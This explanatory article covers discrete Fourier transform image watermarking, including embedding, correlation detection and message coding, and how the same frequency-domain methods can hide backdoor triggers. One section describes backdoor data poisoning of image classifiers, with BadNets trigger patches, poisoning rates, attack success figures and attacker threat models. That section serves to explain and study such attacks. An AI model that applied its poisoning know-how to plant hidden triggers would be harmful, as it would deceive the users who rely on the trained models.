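# Image watermarking with the discrete Fourier transform, and its use to hide backdoor triggers

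## Background: images as sums of waves, watermarks and backdoors

Digital watermarking adds a faint signal to an image, sound recording or video so that a detector can find the signal later. One established way to watermark an image uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites the image as a sum of waves. A program slightly changes the strength of some waves and then converts the sum back into pixels. This spreads the change thinly across the whole image, so people do not notice it.

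In the early 2020s, researchers in machine-learning security used the same operation to hide backdoor triggers. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A hidden trigger has much the same requirement as a watermark, in that a machine should detect the pattern without a person noticing it.

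### The two-dimensional DFT

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. Write $f(m,n)$ for the brightness of the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$, usually an integer from 0 (black) to 255 (white), in an image with $M$ rows and $N$ columns. The DFT turns this grid into another grid of the same size:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m,\,n} f(m,n)\,\exp\bigl(-2\pi j\,(um/M+vn/N)\bigr)$$

The inverse DFT recovers the pixels exactly:

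$$f(m,n)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,\,v} F(u,v)\,\exp\bigl(2\pi j\,(um/M+vn/N)\bigr)$$

The first sum runs over every pixel, with $m$ from 0 to $M-1$ and $n$ from 0 to $N-1$, and the second runs over every coefficient, with $u$ and $v$ in the same two ranges. Here $j$ is the square root of −1, and $\exp(x)$ is $e^x$. Each $F(u,v)$ is the complex coefficient of a wave that completes $u$ cycles from top to bottom of the image and $v$ cycles from left to right. Brayer, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, describes the transform as a way to represent any image as a sum of cosine-like images.

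The factor $1/MN$ can go in either the forward or the inverse transform. *Rotation, scale and translation invariant spread spectrum digital image watermarking* (O'Ruanaidh and Pun, 1998) puts it in the inverse, as above, so $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all the pixel values. *Unitary Transforms and the 2D Discrete Fourier Transform*, a lecture by Stathaki from Imperial College London, puts it in the forward transform, so $F(0,0)$ is their average. The choice rescales every coefficient, so an embedding strength from one paper may not apply in another.

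A complex number has a size and an angle. The size of a coefficient is its magnitude, $|F|=\sqrt{R^2+I^2}$, where $R$ and $I$ are the real and imaginary parts. The angle is its phase, $\phi$. In an ordinary image the coefficients come in pairs, and a pair at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ together contributes

$$\frac{2|F(u,v)|}{MN}\cos\left(2\pi\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)+\phi(u,v)\right)$$

to the pixel at $(m,n)$. Magnitude therefore sets how high the wave rises, and phase sets where its crests lie. The numbers involved are large. In a 512 × 512 image $MN/2$ is 131,072, so making one wave a single grey level higher means adding about 131,000 to the magnitude of both coefficients in its pair.

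Phase matters more than magnitude to what a person sees. MIT's lecture slides *2D Fourier Transforms 2* (2025) combine the phase of a boat photograph with the magnitude of a mandrill photograph, and the result still looks like the boat. The boat also stays recognisable when every magnitude is set to the same value, but removing the phase ruins the picture. The slides attribute this to edges, because a sharp edge exists only where many waves line up, and shifting even one of them can visibly damage it.

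Low frequencies are waves with few cycles, near $(0,0)$, and they make up the parts of a picture where brightness changes slowly. High frequencies make up edges and fine texture. In the squirrel photograph on the course page *Fourier transform*, the blurred grey background is a low-frequency area and the hair of the tail is a high-frequency one. Most of the energy in a natural photograph, meaning the sum of the squared magnitudes, is in a small number of coefficients close to $(0,0)$. Stathaki uses this in a simple compression scheme that keeps those few coefficients, sets the others to zero, and applies the inverse transform. Magnitudes vary so widely that published pictures of a spectrum (the full grid of coefficients) normally show their logarithm, with $(0,0)$ moved to the centre.

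### Four properties that matter later

*A real image has conjugate-symmetric coefficients.* Pixel values are real numbers, so $F(-u,-v)$ is the complex conjugate of $F(u,v)$, with the same magnitude and opposite phase. (Indices wrap around, so in a grid with $N$ columns, column −1 is column $N-1$.) Only about half of the coefficients can therefore be chosen independently. A program that changes $F(u,v)$ must also set $F(-u,-v)$ to the new conjugate, or the inverse transform will produce pixels with imaginary parts.

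*Shifting an image changes only phase.* If the picture moves down by $m_0$ pixels and right by $n_0$, each coefficient gains a factor

$$e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{um_0}{M}+\frac{vn_0}{N}\right)}$$

This factor has magnitude 1, so it leaves every magnitude unchanged. The rule is exact only for a circular shift, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. O'Ruanaidh and Pun treat an ordinary shift as a circular shift followed by cropping.

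*Rotating an image rotates its spectrum by the same angle.* The proof in the MIT slides uses polar coordinates, with distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ for a point in the image, and distance $\omega$ and angle $\varphi$ for a point in the spectrum. The exponent in the transform then becomes $\omega r\cos(\varphi-\theta)$. It depends on the angles only through their difference, so turning the image turns the spectrum by the same amount. In photographs, the horizontal lines of an ocean view produce a strong vertical streak in the spectrum, and the trunks of a forest produce a horizontal one. The proof holds for continuous images. On a pixel grid, the rotated points fall between the old ones, so a program has to interpolate, which introduces small errors.

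*Enlarging an image shrinks its spectrum.* If a picture doubles in size, a stripe that repeated every 8 pixels now repeats every 16, so its frequency in cycles per pixel halves and its coefficient moves halfway to the origin. The index $u$ counts cycles across the whole frame, so it stays the same if the frame grows with the picture and falls if the picture grows inside a fixed frame. Conversely, shrinking an image spreads its spectrum, and a single bright point, the narrowest possible image, has a flat spectrum.

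### A transform by hand

The quickest way to compute a two-dimensional DFT on paper is to transform each row and then each column of the result, as MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) does. For a 2 × 2 image this takes only sums and differences, because the exponentials in the DFT all equal +1 or −1.

| | Pixels | After the rows | After the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 130, 100 | 230, 30 | 340, 40 |
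| Bottom row | 60, 50 | 110, 10 | 120, 20 |

The top row gives 130 + 100 = 230 and 130 − 100 = 30, and the bottom row gives 110 and 10. The first column of these results gives 230 + 110 = 340 and 230 − 110 = 120, and the second gives 30 + 10 = 40 and 30 − 10 = 20. $F(0,0)=340$ is the total brightness, $F(1,0)=120$ is how much brighter the top is than the bottom, $F(0,1)=40$ is how much brighter the left is than the right, and $F(1,1)=20$ is the strength of a checkerboard pattern.

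Suppose the checkerboard coefficient is raised from 20 to 28 before inverting the transform. The extra 8 is divided by $MN=4$, which adds 2 to two of the pixels and subtracts 2 from the other two. The top row becomes 132 and 98, and the bottom row becomes 58 and 52. Fourier watermarks and Fourier triggers both rely on this effect, in which changing one coefficient slightly changes every pixel.

The coefficients of a real 2 × 2 image can only have phases of 0° or 180°, but a 4 × 4 image allows others. If the top-left pixel of a 4 × 4 image is 1 and the rest are 0, all sixteen coefficients equal 1. Moving the bright pixel one column to the right changes the four coefficients in each row to 1, $-j$, −1 and $j$. Their magnitudes are still 1, as the shift property requires, but their phases are now 0°, −90°, 180° and 90°. The second and fourth coefficients are conjugates of each other because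 the image is real.

### The discrete cosine transform

Several watermarks and backdoor attacks instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also used in JPEG compression. The DCT builds the image from cosines at fixed positions, so its coefficients are real numbers with a sign but no phase. It amounts to a DFT of the image joined to its mirror image. The mirroring removes the artificial jump that occurs in the DFT where opposite edges of a photograph wrap around, and concentrates the energy in even fewer coefficients. Unlike DFT magnitudes, however, the sizes of DCT coefficients change when the image is shifted. JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a mark in one block's coefficients affects only that block.

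### What a watermark has to do

A photographer who marks her pictures can run a detector on a suspicious copy and show where it came from. A distributor can put a different mark in each customer's copy to trace a leaked file to the customer who leaked it. O'Ruanaidh and Pun were concerned with copyright violations. Companies now also watermark the output of image and video generators.

A watermark should meet four conflicting requirements. It should be invisible. It should be robust, meaning that a detector can still find it after compression, resizing, cropping, or printing and scanning. Its capacity, the number of bits in the message, should be large enough. It should also be secure against someone who knows the method and wants to read, erase or forge it.

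Invisibility and robustness conflict because people overlook small changes in fine texture, which is carried by high frequencies, but compression discards much of that texture and the mark with it. O'Ruanaidh and Pun therefore hold that a robust mark must sit in the perceptually significant parts of the image, where a clumsy change is most visible. Adding more bits to the mark makes both goals harder to meet. A shorter mark is more likely to be recovered without error, and they give about 100 bits as a typical length. This is very little for an image with a quarter of a million pixels, so the remaining capacity can be used to make the mark more reliable.

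A watermark's security depends on a secret key. Spread-spectrum schemes carry a small message by slightly altering many coefficients, and their key is the seed of a pseudorandom generator. Embedding and extraction need the same seed, so anyone who can read the mark can also write or remove it. A public scheme loses this protection because the key is inside freely available software.

Blind detection works without the cover image, the picture before anyone hid anything in it. Most practical uses need blind detection, since a detector that scans the web cannot hold every original. A detector that has the cover image can fairly easily line it up with a copy that someone has shifted, rotated and resized, but a blind detector has to search over four unknowns (two offsets, an angle and a scale), and stretching or shearing adds more. The shift, rotation and scaling properties of the DFT can shorten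 that search, which is a large part of the transform's appeal for watermarking.

Papers on watermarks, and later on hidden triggers, usually put a number on invisibility. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and altered pixels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the two images are closer. In the 2 × 2 example every pixel changed by 2, so the MSE is 4 and the PSNR is about 42 dB. The MSE can also be computed from the DFT coefficients, because the DFT preserves energy up to a constant. It equals the sum of the squared coefficient changes divided by $(MN)^2$, which here is 64/16 = 4. PSNR doesn't depend on where the error falls. Changing only one of the four pixels, by 4, also gives an MSE of 4, though that may be easier to spot than a change of 2 in every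 pixel.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is meant to match human perception more closely. Both images are fed to a trained neural network, and the differences between its internal responses at several layers are combined using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more similar. Neither measure replaces a test with people, and a change with low error can still leave obvious traces in the spectrum.

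### Backdoors and the BadNets patch

A backdoored classifier has two modes of behaviour. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, define it against an honest model $h$. The backdoored model $g$ gives $g(x)=h(x)$ for an ordinary input $x$, and gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the input carries the trigger. For a visible patch, the operation that adds the trigger is

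$$T(x)=(1-w)\odot x+w\odot p$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $w$ is a mask with 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Under the mask the pattern replaces the picture, and outside it the picture stays untouched.

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which the US standards agency NIST (2025) counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. They stamped the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies false labels and added them to the training set. Then they trained a standard network without altering its architecture.

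Training adjusts the network to fit all the examples, so it learns the backdoor along with the digits. Only the bright pixel separates a stamped 7 with the label 3 from an ordinary 7. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit network that responded specifically to the trigger.

They tried all 90 pairs of true and false digits. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and the backdoored networks failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of stamped images. In a harder variant, where the network had to label each stamped digit as the next digit up, the failure rate was 0.56%.

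In the traffic-sign experiment, the backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the sign carried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each the size of a sticky note. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

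Three numbers summarise such an experiment. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, define them in the way most papers follow:

- The **poisoning rate** is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Some papers instead quote a share of the target class alone, which makes the figure look much larger.
- The **attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered test images for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A careful test leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. With ten equal classes, including them would hand even an honest model an ASR of around 10%.
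- **Clean accuracy** is the backdoored model's accuracy on images without the trigger. It means little until one compares it with the same model trained on clean data.

Gu and colleagues saw the trade-off between these numbers on MNIST. As the share of stamped images grew, errors on stamped images fell and errors on clean ones rose. The attack already worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training set. The effect does not depend on deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports results for simpler classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. ASR was between 0.967 and 1 in every condition, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear support vector machine at a 20% poisoning rate.

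### Where the attacker stands

How serious a backdoor is depends on what its maker has to control. The survey by Li and colleagues separates three situations:

| Attacker's position | Attacker controls | User still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies some data | The poisoned examples | Data cleaning, training, the model and its inputs |
| Does the whole training | Data and training procedure, but not the architecture | The returned model and its inputs |
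| Distributes a finished model | Data, procedure, architecture and weights | The inputs, and the model too if the user has its files |

An attack that needs only poisoned data also works from the two stronger positions. The reverse does not hold, so a high ASR achieved by an attacker who ran the whole training process is little evidence that an attacker who can only add images to a public dataset would succeed.

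Gu and colleagues studied the two stronger positions. In one, a user sends an architecture and data to a training service and accepts the returned model if it does well on held-out images. A backdoored model passes this check because the held-out images contain no trigger. In the other, a user downloads a model and adapts it to a new task. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, but only 61.6% of triggered ones, so the backdoor still had an effect, though a weaker one.

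There is little evidence of backdoor attacks outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. It lists a few documented cases of poisoning, including the Gmail spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, but describes none of them as a backdoor.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A triggered image resembles an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. An adversarial example exploits a flaw in a model trained without tampering, and its maker usually has to search for the right alteration by querying the model or computing its gradients. A backdoor attacker instead picks a pattern first, arranges for the model to learn to respond to it during training, and then only has to add the pattern to an input. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature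 that require control of both training data and test data.

Universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many different images, can look like backdoor triggers. Testing the pattern on an honestly trained model distinguishes the two. When Gu and colleagues added the yellow square to traffic signs, an honestly trained network's accuracy fell from 90% to 82%. The accuracy of a network they had trained to misread any sign with the square fell from 86.4% to 1.3%, so most of that drop came from the training.

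Defences against adversarial examples do not automatically protect against backdoors. Li and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small alterations, may increase the risk from backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because classifiers are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them.

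## Writing a mark into Fourier coefficients and reading it back

Backdoor attacks that hide triggers in Fourier coefficients build on a procedure that watermarking researchers worked out in the 1990s. In a 512 × 512 greyscale image, which has $MN=262{,}144$ pixels, the procedure might mark 1,000 pairs of coefficients.

### Embedding step by step

1. The program takes the luminance, meaning the brightness of each pixel. For a colour image this is usually $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, and for a greyscale image it is the image itself.
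2. It computes the DFT and converts each coefficient to a magnitude and a phase.
3. It uses the secret key to choose which coefficients to change. In the example the candidates lie in a ring between 60 and 100 cycles from the origin, which holds about 10,000 pairs. A pseudorandom generator seeded with the key picks 1,000 pairs and gives each a sign $w_i$, with 500 pairs getting +1 and 500 getting −1.
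4. It raises the magnitude by a fixed amount $D$ where the sign is +1 and lowers it by $D$ where the sign is −1. The phase stays as it was.
5. It copies each new magnitude to the mirror coefficient at $(-u,-v)$.
6. It applies the inverse DFT, rounds every pixel to a whole number and clips anything below 0 or above 255. In a colour image it adds the change in brightness equally to red, green and blue before rounding.

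With $D=13{,}107$, each pair adds a wave of height $2D/MN$, or 0.1 grey level. A wave of height $a$ has a mean square of $a^2/2$, and the mean squares of waves with different frequencies add up. The mean squared error from 1,000 waves is therefore 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, so a typical pixel changes by about 2.2 grey levels and the PSNR is 41 dB. The random signs keep the waves from all peaking at the same pixel, which would change it by 100 grey levels and leave a bright dot.

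A wave 0.1 grey level high can survive rounding to whole grey levels because the rounding errors are nearly independent from pixel to pixel, so they mostly cancel when the DFT adds them up. Rounding moves each pixel by up to 0.5 in either direction, with a variance of 1/12, so the typical error in a coefficient is $\sqrt{262{,}144/12}$, or about 148, which is roughly 1% of $D$. Clipping does more damage, but only in areas that are almost pure black or pure white, where it cuts off one side of the added pattern.

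### Adding or multiplying

The rule in step 4 is additive. The usual alternative is multiplicative, and changes each magnitude in proportion to its size:

$$|F'_i|=|F_i|+D\,w_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad |F'_i|=|F_i|\,(1+\alpha w_i)$$

To compare the additive and multiplicative rules, assume that the magnitudes in the example's ring average 40,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000. Both figures would be lower for a smooth picture and higher for a heavily textured one. With the assumed figures, setting $\alpha=0.29$ gives the same total pixel error as $D=13{,}107$. The additive rule can more than double a coefficient of 10,000 but changes one of 80,000 by only 16%, while the multiplicative rule changes both by 29%. The multiplicative rule also never produces a negative magnitude as long as $\alpha w_i$ stays above −1. The additive rule can lower a coefficient weaker than $D$ only to zero, so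 the mark loses a little strength there.

The multiplicative rule usually hides a mark better because of contrast masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Podilchuk and Delp (2001), in a review of watermarking, note that masking is strongest when the two patterns have the same frequency, orientation and location. The multiplicative rule adds each wave in proportion to one already in the image that has the same frequency and orientation.

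A mark added to the DFT of a whole image does not necessarily match the image's texture in location, which is a weakness of this approach. For example, if the lower half of a photograph is forest and the upper half is clear sky, the forest makes certain coefficients large, so the multiplicative rule changes them a lot. The added waves also cover the sky, where no texture masks them. Schemes that work on small blocks or on wavelets (short, localised waves) can avoid this. Podilchuk and Delp describe two that use a model of human vision to estimate how much change a viewer would fail to notice at each place in the image, and then embed up to that limit.

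### Why the middle band

The ring in the example leaves out the lowest and highest frequencies. Cedillo-Hernandez, Garcia-Ugalde and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Object-Based Watermarking Using SURF Feature Matching and DFT Domain*, measured what happens in each band. They hid 64 bits in the DFT magnitudes of 512 × 512 images, using two coefficients per bit, at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,v)$. These are not mirrors of each other, so a program can set them independently. To write a 1, the program makes the first magnitude larger than the second by at least a set margin, and to write a 0, it does the reverse. A detector can then read the bit just by checking which magnitude is larger.

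| Band | Distance from origin | Average PSNR | Bits correct after JPEG at quality 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 to 24 | 39.69 dB | 82% |
| Middle | 80 to 81 | 46.85 dB | 89% |
| High | 252 to 253 | 47.48 dB | 59% |

Guessing would get 50% of the bits right, so the researchers counted a mark as present only if at least 75% were right. Marks in the high band damaged the picture least, but strong JPEG compression destroyed most of them. Marks in the low band survived compression but visibly distorted the picture. Marks in the middle band left the picture almost as good as those in the high band did, and more of their bits survived than in either of the other bands.

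The same experiments show that a high PSNR does not guarantee an invisible mark. When Cedillo-Hernandez and colleagues increased the embedding strength, noise became visible at about 60. At 100 it was plain in a close-up of Lena, a standard test photograph, although the PSNR was still 40.05 dB. They settled on a strength of 55, which gave an average PSNR of 45.91 dB. The mark in the example here, with a PSNR of 41 dB, could therefore be visible.

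### Magnitude or phase

A program can also write the mark into the phases and leave the magnitudes unchanged. *Phase watermarking of digital images* (O'Ruanaidh, Dowling and Boland, 1996) proposed this for three reasons. First, phase affects what people see more than magnitude does, so an attacker who changes the phases enough to remove the mark will also spoil the picture. Second, communications engineers already knew that a signal carried by an angle can resist noise better than one carried by an amplitude. Third, phase is relatively insensitive to contrast. Doubling the contrast doubles every magnitude except possibly that of $F(0,0)$, but doesn't change the phases.

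A program that adds $\delta$ to the phase at $(u,v)$ must subtract $\delta$ at $(-u,-v)$. A coefficient that is its own mirror, such as $F(0,0)$, must stay real, so it cannot carry a phase mark.

O'Ruanaidh and colleagues also worked out how noise affects phase. A coefficient can be drawn as an arrow of length $r$. Noise moves the tip of the arrow by a small random step, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of two perpendicular directions. Only the sideways part of the step turns the arrow, and when the step is small, the angle in radians is roughly that part divided by $r$. The phase error therefore has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/r$ radians. They checked this against 100,000 simulated samples with $r=5\sigma$ and found a close fit.

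In the 512 × 512 example, rounding adds an error of about 105 in each direction of the complex plane. This changes the phase of a coefficient of magnitude 40,000 by only about 0.15°, but changes the phase of one of magnitude 1,000 by about 6°. O'Ruanaidh and colleagues therefore marked only coefficients whose share of the total energy was above a threshold.

They tested the method on a 256 × 256 image divided into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The image carried 9,920 bits without visible artefacts, which is nearly ten per block and about a hundred times as many as a typical robust watermark carries. The mark survived JPEG compression at 15:1, but they did not report how many bits could be read correctly after compression. The simplest way to read the mark was to compare the marked image with the original. To make the mark readable without the original, they suggested rounding the phases to a few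 standard values, then encoding the message as small departures from those values. Coarser rounding leaves room for a stronger mark but reduces the number of bits and degrades the picture.

The argument from human vision is weaker for small changes, because the evidence that phase matters comes from experiments that replace or remove every phase in an image. For a single coefficient, pixel error depends only on how far the coefficient moves in the complex plane. Rotating a coefficient of magnitude 40,000 by 19° moves it by about 13,100, which causes the same pixel error as changing its magnitude by $D$ in the example.

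Storing the mark in phase also has a serious practical drawback, because shifting the image changes the phases. By the shift property of the DFT, moving a 512-pixel-wide image sideways by one pixel changes the phase of a wave with 80 horizontal cycles by 56°. A detector that does not know about the shift will misread the mark. The magnitudes, however, are unchanged if the shift is circular. *A secure robust digital image watermark* (O'Ruanaidh and Pereira, 1998) puts the mark in the magnitudes.

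### The scheme of Cox, Kilian, Leighton and Shamoon

In 1996 and 1997 Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian, Tom Leighton and Talal Shamoon published what Podilchuk and Delp call one of the most influential works on watermarking. They treated the image as a noisy communication channel and the watermark as a weak signal sent over it by spread spectrum, a technique from radio. A receiver that knows the pattern can add up the many small changes, but jamming the signal requires strong noise on all of the frequencies. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira credit Tirkel and Osborne with being the first to suggest spread spectrum for images.

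Their other main idea was to put the mark in the perceptually significant parts of the image. O'Ruanaidh and colleagues say that they and Cox's group reached this principle independently. Many earlier schemes had used the least significant bits of pixels or other details that people barely notice. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, a patent on the method, points out that an attacker can randomise such details without harming the picture, but will ruin the image before damaging the significant components enough to remove the mark.

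The mark $W$ is a list of, for instance, 1,000 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A program changes each selected coefficient $x_i$ of the cover image to

$$x'_i=x_i\,(1+\alpha w_i)$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ as the suggested compromise between invisibility and robustness. A typical coefficient thus changes by about 10%. Cox's group chose normally distributed numbers over a list of +1s and −1s because they hold up better when several customers combine differently marked copies of the same picture.

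To check a suspicious copy, the detector subtracts the cover image's coefficients from those of the copy and solves for an estimated mark $W^*$. It then computes a similarity score:

$$\text{sim}(W,W^*)=\frac{W\cdot W^*}{\sqrt{W^*\cdot W^*}}$$

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the copy is independent of $W$, this score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever $W^*$ looks like, so a score above 5 is very unlikely to occur by chance. A perfect copy of a 1,000-number mark would score about $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 32, so even a heavily damaged copy can score above 5.

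Their main experiments used the DCT of the whole image, not the DFT. The patent describes the choice of transform as not critical. The DCT's compactness helps compression, but a watermarking program gains little from it because it discards no coefficients. The patent recommends the fast Fourier transform because it is easier to compute. The argument is reasonable, but the robustness results are for the DCT.

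In those tests the detector's response to the correct mark stayed well above chance after each of the following:

- shrinking the image to half its width and height and enlarging it again;
- JPEG compression at 10% quality, which left visible distortion, and even at 5%;
- dithering, which replaces smooth shades with patterns of dots;
- cropping to the central quarter, with the missing part filled in from the original;
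- printing, photocopying and scanning.

Five marks embedded one after another in the same image all stood out clearly when the detector tried 1,000 candidates. Averaging five differently marked copies did not remove the marks.

Simple processing of the extracted mark $W^*$ helped in the harder cases. For the printed and photocopied image, the researchers subtracted the average of $W^*$ and kept only the sign of each number, so that a few badly distorted coefficients could not dominate the score.

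These results depend heavily on the cover image, which the detector used to subtract the picture, restore the correct size and fill in the cropped areas. O'Ruanaidh and Pun also objected to the need for a database of marks to compare against and to the amount of computation. A blind detector works without the cover image, so the picture itself becomes its main source of noise.

### Reading a mark by correlation

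A blind detector with the key can regenerate the list of chosen coefficients and their signs. It then computes a correlation, which here is the average of the magnitudes after multiplying each by its sign:

$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,|F_i|$$

In an unmarked image, the signs are unrelated to the magnitudes, so the 500 positive and 500 negative terms nearly cancel and $c$ is close to zero. To mark an image, the program raises the magnitudes with positive signs by $D$ and lowers those with negative signs by $D$. This adds $D$ to every term, so $c$ is close to $D$.

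With the assumed standard deviation of 20,000 and $n=1{,}000$, the correlation in unmarked images has a standard deviation of $20{,}000/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 632. The mark raises the correlation to about 13,107, which is 20.7 standard deviations above zero. This ignores the small loss from coefficients too weak to be lowered by the full $D$. None of the thousand waves would stand out alone, since $D$ is smaller than the ordinary variation between coefficients. The detector can still find the mark because the mark adds up in proportion to $n$, while the image noise adds up only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

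By the same reasoning, the strength needed on each coefficient is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an owner who spreads the mark over four times as many coefficients can halve the strength on each. Marking 4,000 pairs with $D=6{,}554$ gives the same correlation score and PSNR as before, but each wave is only 0.05 grey levels high.

The detector reports a mark if the correlation exceeds a threshold. A low threshold produces false alarms, in which the detector finds a mark in an unmarked image, and a high one produces misses. Under the normal distribution, a threshold of 5 standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3.5 million. The mark in the example scores far above the threshold, so its owner could make it fainter. Halving $D$ on the original 1,000 pairs raises the PSNR to 47 dB and still gives a score of 10.4.

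Counting bits leads to a similar calculation. If an image carries no mark, each of the 64 bits that Cedillo-Hernandez and colleagues read has an even chance of matching the owner's pattern. The probability that at least $T$ of $L$ bits match is

$$P_{\text{fa}}=\sum_{z=T}^{L}\frac{L!}{z!\,(L-z)!}\left(\frac12\right)^{L}$$

The probability that an unmarked image matches at least 48 of the 64 bits, the required 75%, is 3.86 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 26,000. That is low enough for checking one disputed picture. But a program that scanned a million unmarked images would raise about 39 false alarms, so a search of the web needs a stricter threshold.

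Such small probabilities are only as reliable as the statistical model behind them. O'Ruanaidh and colleagues generated data similar to one of Cox's experiments and calculated odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 that the mark was the right one rather than one of 999 others. They thought such odds would be a better way to present evidence in court, but added that the result depends on the model's assumptions and called for more detailed study of how real distortions affect a mark.

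Correlation also helps to explain why Cox's group could favour the strongest coefficients while many blind schemes use the middle band. If the cover image is available, subtracting it removes almost all of the noise, leaving only rounding errors, and the score in the example would rise from 20.7 to nearly 4,000. Without the cover image, stronger coefficients are also noisier. The magnitudes in photographs fall roughly in proportion to $1/\text{frequency}$, so a ring at 20 cycles has magnitudes about four times as large and as variable as a ring at 80. At 20 cycles, the same $D$ would give a score of only about 5. A multiplicative mark with the same $\alpha$ would keep its score, but it would make the pixel error four times as large and lower the PSNR to 29 dB.

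### Sending a message

Correlation with one sequence can show only whether that sequence is present. To embed a message, O'Ruanaidh and Pun, and O'Ruanaidh and Pereira, use many sequences. Their method splits the message into symbols of, for instance, 8 bits, which gives each symbol 256 possible values. For each position in the message, the program uses the key to generate a long pseudorandom sequence, then starts reading it at the point given by the symbol's value. A symbol with the value 65 becomes the stretch of numbers that begins 65 places in. The program adds up the stretches for all the symbols and embeds the sum in the chosen coefficients.

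The detector regenerates the long sequences and, for each position, tries all 256 starting points. The starting point with the highest correlation gives the symbol. Repeated letters cause no confusion because each position has its own sequence. The demonstration message was "This is a watermark", which has 19 characters and so needs 19 sequences. The sum of many sequences looks like ordinary noise, and its amplitude grows with the square root of their number, so a 100-symbol message has about ten times the amplitude of a single symbol.

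Independent sequences also allow several marks in one image. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira propose three: a public mark that anyone can read and that names the owner, a private mark that only the owner can read, and a mark with a fixed key that the owner uses to search the web efficiently.

For a fixed total pixel error, each added symbol leaves less energy for the others. In the 512 × 512 example, each symbol in an 8-symbol (64-bit) message scores about 6.2 standard deviations, after allowing for interference from the other seven. The chance that one of the 255 wrong values scores higher than the correct one is about 1 in 1,000. With 20 symbols (160 bits), the score falls to 3.9, and about one symbol in six is read incorrectly. Cedillo-Hernandez and colleagues saw the same trade-off with their pairs of coefficients. They read every bit correctly for messages of 16 to 64 bits, but accuracy fell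 as the length increased to 1,024 bits.

Error correction can repair some errors in reading the mark. When the detector picks the wrong symbol, several neighbouring bits are usually wrong together, so O'Ruanaidh and Pun chose Reed–Solomon codes, which correct whole symbols. These codes add check symbols to the message. For every two check symbols, the decoder can repair one wrong symbol at an unknown position or two missing symbols at known positions, called erasures. The detector can also mark a symbol as an erasure when its best correlation is too weak to trust.

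A common Reed–Solomon code for 8-bit symbols produces 255 symbols, far too many for a typical watermark. O'Ruanaidh and Pun embed only some of them and have the detector treat the rest as erasures. For a message of 12 symbols, or 96 bits, the full code adds 243 check symbols. If the program embeds only 20 of the 255 symbols, each of the 235 missing ones uses up one check symbol, and the remaining 8 can correct up to four wrong symbols. In the 20-symbol case above, where about three errors are likely, the detector would recover the complete message roughly four times in five. A stronger mark or a shorter message would make recovery more reliable.

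### Why plain correlation is not the best detector

Correlation is the best possible detector when the mark is additive and the noise follows a normal distribution. Neither condition holds for a multiplicative mark in Fourier magnitudes, because the size of the change depends on the coefficient, and magnitudes cannot be negative and have a skewed distribution. Barni, Bartolini and colleagues (2001) therefore derived a detector for such marks from the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which minimizes the rate of misses for a fixed false-alarm rate. In their tests it was more robust than correlation.

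The criterion leads to a likelihood ratio. For each coefficient, the detector asks how probable the observed magnitude would be with the mark and how probable it would be without it, and it multiplies the ratios together. This requires a model of unmarked magnitudes. Barni, Bartolini and colleagues (2003), in *Optimum Decoding and Detection of Multiplicative Watermarks*, use the Weibull distribution, which has a scale $\theta$ that sets the typical size and a shape $\beta$ that sets how lopsided the curve is. Under that model, the logarithm of the ratio for a single yes-or-no mark works out as

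$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{|F_i|}{\theta_i}\right)^{\beta_i}\left(1-(1+\alpha w_i)^{-\beta_i}\right)-\beta_i\ln(1+\alpha w_i)\right]$$

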